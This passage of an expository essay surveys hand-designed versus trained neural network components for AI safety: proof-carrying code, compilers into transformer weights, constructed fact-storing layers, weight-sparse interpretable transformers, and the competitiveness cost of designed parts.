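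Avoiding gradient descent doesn't by itself provide this knowledge. The best fact-storing construction by Garcia and colleagues gets its weights from least squares, and a person couldn't tell from those weights which facts they store. The simpler version comes with a theorem about the margin between the right answer and the others, which is more useful for safety than avoiding training.

### Programs, proofs and compilers

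The most ambitious plan is in *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023). Tegmark and Omohundro want powerful AI to consist of *proof-carrying code*, which is software that comes with a machine-checkable proof that it meets a specification. AI would discover the algorithms and write both the code and the proof. People would control the specification, with AI helping them make it complete, and secure hardware would run only code with a valid proof. Proofs can be very hard to find but are easy to check. A complete checker for the proof language Metamath takes about 300 lines of Python. Tegmark and Omohundro don't expect the final code to be a neural network, because the inside of a language model looks too messy to verify.

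In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues grouped this plan with related ones under the name *guaranteed safe AI*. This approach needs a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that checks the AI against both. The AI may still be a trained network.

Other researchers write programs directly into network weights. Tracr, a compiler that Google DeepMind published in 2023, translates programs in a small language called RASP into transformer weights. ALTA, a compiler from 2024, also handles programs with loops. Shaw and colleagues used a compiled network of this kind, which computed parity perfectly, as a starting point for training. A compiler guarantees that the weights carry out the program, but someone has to know the program first.

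Michaud and colleagues went in the opposite direction in 2024. They trained small recurrent networks on 62 simple algorithmic tasks, simplified the networks automatically, and were able to turn them into short Python programs for 32 of the tasks. With this method, gradient descent finds the algorithm, and people can read and verify the resulting program.

### Would anyone use a part that performs worse?

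The case against designed parts is that developers install whatever performs best. If a trained part stores more facts in the same space, a company that uses the designed one falls behind its rivals, so developers don't deploy the safe design. Christiano applies a similar test to alignment methods in general. In the discussion under *Returning to ARC*, he counts a method as having broken down if it can't get "competitive work" out of an AI system without the system taking over.

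Tegmark and Omohundro reply that verified code needn't perform worse. In their view, neural networks are powerful because they can learn, and they can learn because the loss changes smoothly with the weights. Once training has found a good algorithm, they say, ordinary software can run it just as efficiently.

Addition fits this argument well, since the smallest hand-written adder has 5 parameters and the smallest trained one has 57. Random facts fit it too, if the designer may use ordinary software. A plain table of 10,000 facts with 1,000 possible labels takes about 100,000 bits, which is close to the minimum from the counting argument. A trained network that holds 2 bits of facts per parameter takes 800,000 bits for the same facts, at 16 bits per parameter. So the margin in fact storage applies to facts written into network weights, not to facts in a database.

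The argument is weakest for tasks where nobody can state the algorithm, such as judging whether a photograph shows a cat. There is no construction to compare with the trained network, so the remaining hope is to extract a program from the weights. This can be hard even for a tiny network with a simple task. Researchers only partly understand the network that finds the second-largest of ten numbers.

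Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that safety would justify great expense. They ask whether human survival is worth $1 trillion or $50 trillion, at a time when the world economy produced about $105 trillion a year. And if all powerful hardware could run only proved code, a rival couldn't gain an advantage by using the trained part. But this would require worldwide enforcement, which is a political problem rather than an engineering one.

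### The price in parameters

A part that has to exchange vectors with a trained model may need to be a network itself, and then the margin does apply. The first construction in the random-fact challenge stored 9.7 times fewer facts than a trained network at 90 percent accuracy. Since capacity is nearly proportional to the number of parameters, a construction that stores as many facts needs about 9.7 times as many parameters. In the challenge, all the dimensions grow together and the parameter count grows with their square, so the network would have to be √9.7, or about 3.1, times as wide. (With the construction's fitted exponent of 1.93 instead of 2, the figure is 3.2.)

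A larger model fixes the length of the input and output vectors of a network inside it. Only the number of hidden neurons can grow, so it has to grow by the full factor of 9.7.

The effect on the whole model depends on how much of it people replace. If the trained part holds a share s of the parameters and the designed one needs k times as many, the model grows by a factor of

1 + s(k − 1)

The table gives this calculation for factors of 3, 9.7 and 20. Garcia and colleagues' best construction needed at most a factor of 3 inside a transformer, and 20 is the gap for the encoder-decoder construction on its own.

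| Share of the model replaced | k = 3 | k = 9.7 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.02 | 1.09 | 1.19 |
| 10% | 1.2 | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| Two thirds | 2.3 | 6.8 | 13.7 |

MLPs hold roughly two thirds of a standard transformer's non-embedding weights. Replacing all the MLPs with designed versions would add a great deal of overhead, but replacing only one critical part would add little, even at the worst of these factors. Competition is therefore a strong argument against designing a whole model but a weak one against designing a small component, such as one that decides whether a request needs human approval.

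If a construction's capacity grows with a smaller exponent than a trained network's, no fixed multiple of the trained network's parameters is enough to match it at every size. For example, if a construction with P parameters stores 2 × P^0.75 facts and a trained network with P parameters stores 2 × P, the construction needs 22 times as many parameters to match a trained network of 10,000 parameters, and 464 times as many to match one of 100 million.

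In fact storage, the best constructions have mostly trailed trained networks by only a roughly constant factor. That factor can also shrink quickly. The AI agents' solutions to the random-fact challenge would bring k close to 1 for that task.

### Putting a fact layer into a transformer

These figures assume that a designed part still works once it is installed. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* tested this by putting a finished fact-storing layer into a one-layer transformer, freezing it, and training the rest of the model. The transformer had to find the one key hidden in a sequence of meaningless tokens and give the matching value.

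A correct answer doesn't prove that the model used the layer, because it could have memorised the facts in its attention weights. To test this, the layer was replaced with one that held different facts. With large enough layers, the model's answers matched the new facts more than 99 percent of the time, for both constructed and trained layers.

The researchers had to adapt the surrounding transformer to keep the keys in a form that the layer could read. They removed the residual connections, made the model and the layer share the same embeddings, and fixed the two attention matrices that determine what information gets passed along.

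They then moved to simple English sentences about books, such as "The author of 1984 is George Orwell". The model could send each word either to the frozen fact layer or to a small trainable layer for everything else. When they swapped the fact layer without any retraining, the model named the new authors with more than 99 percent accuracy, and its loss on the other words rose by about 3 percent. However, gradient descent had produced all the fact layers in this part of the study, so the results show that a fact layer can be replaced but leave open whether a hand-built one would work in a language model.

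Garcia and colleagues compared replacing a layer of a small transformer with other ways of editing the facts it stores. They scored each edit on whether the changed facts were correct, the other facts stayed the same, and the changes carried over to rephrased questions. With 10 percent of the facts changed, swapping in a trained layer scored 0.999 and the best rival editing method 0.550. In a separate test with constructed layers, swapping scored above 0.98 and the best rival 0.847. The rivals were designed to adjust the weights of large pretrained models, so a small transformer built around a replaceable layer gives swapping an advantage. Still, the constructed layer scored only slightly lower than the trained one. The fixed interface between the layer and the rest of the model made the swap possible, and it works with either trained or constructed weights.

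### More facts, less usable

*Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* also found that the layers that store the most facts can be the hardest for a transformer to use. It measured *capacity*, the share of a set of facts that a layer stores, and *usability*, the share of those stored facts that the transformer retrieves. *Whitening* the embeddings stretches them so that they spread more evenly in all directions. More whitening increased capacity but reduced usability. These layers were also trained, so nobody has yet measured the trade-off for constructed ones.

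Usability fell as the layers became steeper, that is, as a small change in the input could cause a larger change in the output. Garcia and colleagues suspect that steep layers make it harder to train the model around them. They also point to noise, because attention never delivers exactly the key that the layer stores. Suppose the right value leads its closest rival by 0.5, and the lead can change by at most 10 for every unit of change in the key. Any error in the key smaller than 0.05 is harmless. If the layer is five times as steep, only errors smaller than 0.01 are guaranteed to be harmless.

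Comparing layers by how many facts they can store therefore doesn't quite measure what a safety engineer needs. A layer that stores more facts by accepting tiny margins could fail if its inputs are even slightly off.

### Training networks that people can read

One can let gradient descent find a mechanism under restrictions that keep it readable, instead of writing the mechanism by hand. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers at OpenAI on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, and gradually lowered the number that could remain. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

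For each of 20 simple tasks, they then removed as much of the network as they could while keeping the loss on that task low. The circuits that remained were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary transformers with the same training loss. One circuit, which closes a string with the same type of quotation mark that opened it, has nine connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head copies the type to the end of the string.

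Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far. One open bracket in 10 tokens gives the same average as two in 20, so Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would make mistakes on long nested lists. It did, and so did ordinary transformers of similar ability. Nobody had specified this mechanism, but reading it revealed a fault that testing on short lists would have missed.

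Sparse models carry much more overhead than constructed fact layers. Gao and colleagues estimate that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and doubt that they will ever reach the frontier. Enlarging the network while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed made it both more capable and easier to interpret, but achieving both was no longer easy beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review from November, still lists that limit and the extra computation as open problems. Below that limit, though, sparsity makes models considerably easier to interpret. According to *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be explained one by one, which isn't true of ordinary models.

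A hybrid of designed and trained parts reduces this disadvantage. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (Mack, Tou and colleagues, 2026) adds a bottleneck before every MLP so that only a few features pass through at a time. The directions that represent these features come from a formula instead of training. The formula takes each feature's number in binary and gives every coordinate a plus or minus sign, depending on whether a certain subset of the bits contains an even or odd number of ones. For vectors with 2,048 coordinates, this guarantees that no two directions overlap by more than about 0.045.

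Mack and colleagues estimate that their 1.3-billion-parameter model needs 8 to 14 times as much compute as an ordinary transformer. After training on 20 billion tokens, it reached about the same loss as an ordinary transformer trained on 3 billion. Its features matched or outperformed those of sparse autoencoders on several interpretability tests.

However, only this model's code is hand-written. Training determines what each feature represents and what the MLPs do with it, so people can read the model more easily but haven't specified what it does. The same is true of the weight-sparse transformers. Neither approach therefore produces the system Tegmark and Omohundro want, one that does only what its specification allows.

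### Guarantees for trained parts

A trained layer can have a guarantee too. If it holds 16,000 facts, a developer can check it by running all 16,000 keys through it. The calculation about noisy keys also works for trained layers, because it needs only the leads and a limit on the steepness. A proof would need a limit that holds everywhere, whereas the usability experiments estimated steepness from 100 sampled keys. If a limit that holds everywhere is available for the trained layer, a developer gets the guarantee and keeps the better performance.

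This is probably the strongest reply to the argument from competition, but it only works when the proof is practical to produce. Even for the small transformers that Gross and colleagues studied, shorter proofs guaranteed much lower accuracy than the models actually had. A designer can choose weights that make the proof easy, as Hänni and colleagues did by avoiding negative weights in their sparse construction, but the part then performs worse. With a trained part, the proof is longer or the guarantee is weaker. Which drawback is smaller will depend on the part.

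ARC wants to find explanations of why a trained network does well in training, use them to predict what the network will do on unfamiliar inputs, and then train it against any bad behavior they predict. This plan doesn't depend on closing any margin, because nobody has to replace the network with a construction. But in *Returning to ARC*, Christiano gives the plan about a 10 percent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes the group's work obsolete.

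### Problems that a zero margin wouldn't solve

Even if designed parts performed as well as trained ones, the specification could still be wrong. A verified fact layer returns the stored author for every book, but the stored author may be incorrect, or the attention layer may pass on the key for a different book. In both cases the system gives a wrong answer even though the proof about the layer remains valid. The trained parts around a designed one can also learn to perform its function, so the researchers had to swap layers to find out whether their transformer was using the one they had installed.

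Tegmark and Omohundro suggest starting with requirements that are easy to state, for example that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. They put off the question of how to formalise "don't drive humanity extinct", and measurements of fact storage or addition don't help answer it.

A proof about the physical world also depends on assumptions about it. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who warns that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physics is revised. He also suspects that any system simple enough to prove safe would need an infeasible amount of computation.

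Tegmark and Omohundro argue from a theorem of Gödel's that, because computers have finitely many states, any safety property without a proof can be violated. Every true safety property therefore has a proof, but that proof may be no shorter than a list of all the cases. A prompt of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10^470 possible versions, so the existence of a proof doesn't mean that anyone could find or check it.

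The evidence for designed parts also comes from very small models. The layer-swapping experiments used one-layer transformers and sentences built from templates. Garcia and colleagues note that their analysis doesn't cover pretrained language models or questions that combine several facts, such as where the author of a given book was born. In a deep model, a designed layer would receive its keys from many trained layers and pass its answers to many more, so keeping the interface fixed may be much harder. Gao and colleagues raise a more basic worry, that capable models may do some complex tasks in ways that have no simple description, in which case people would have no short mechanism to write for those tasks.
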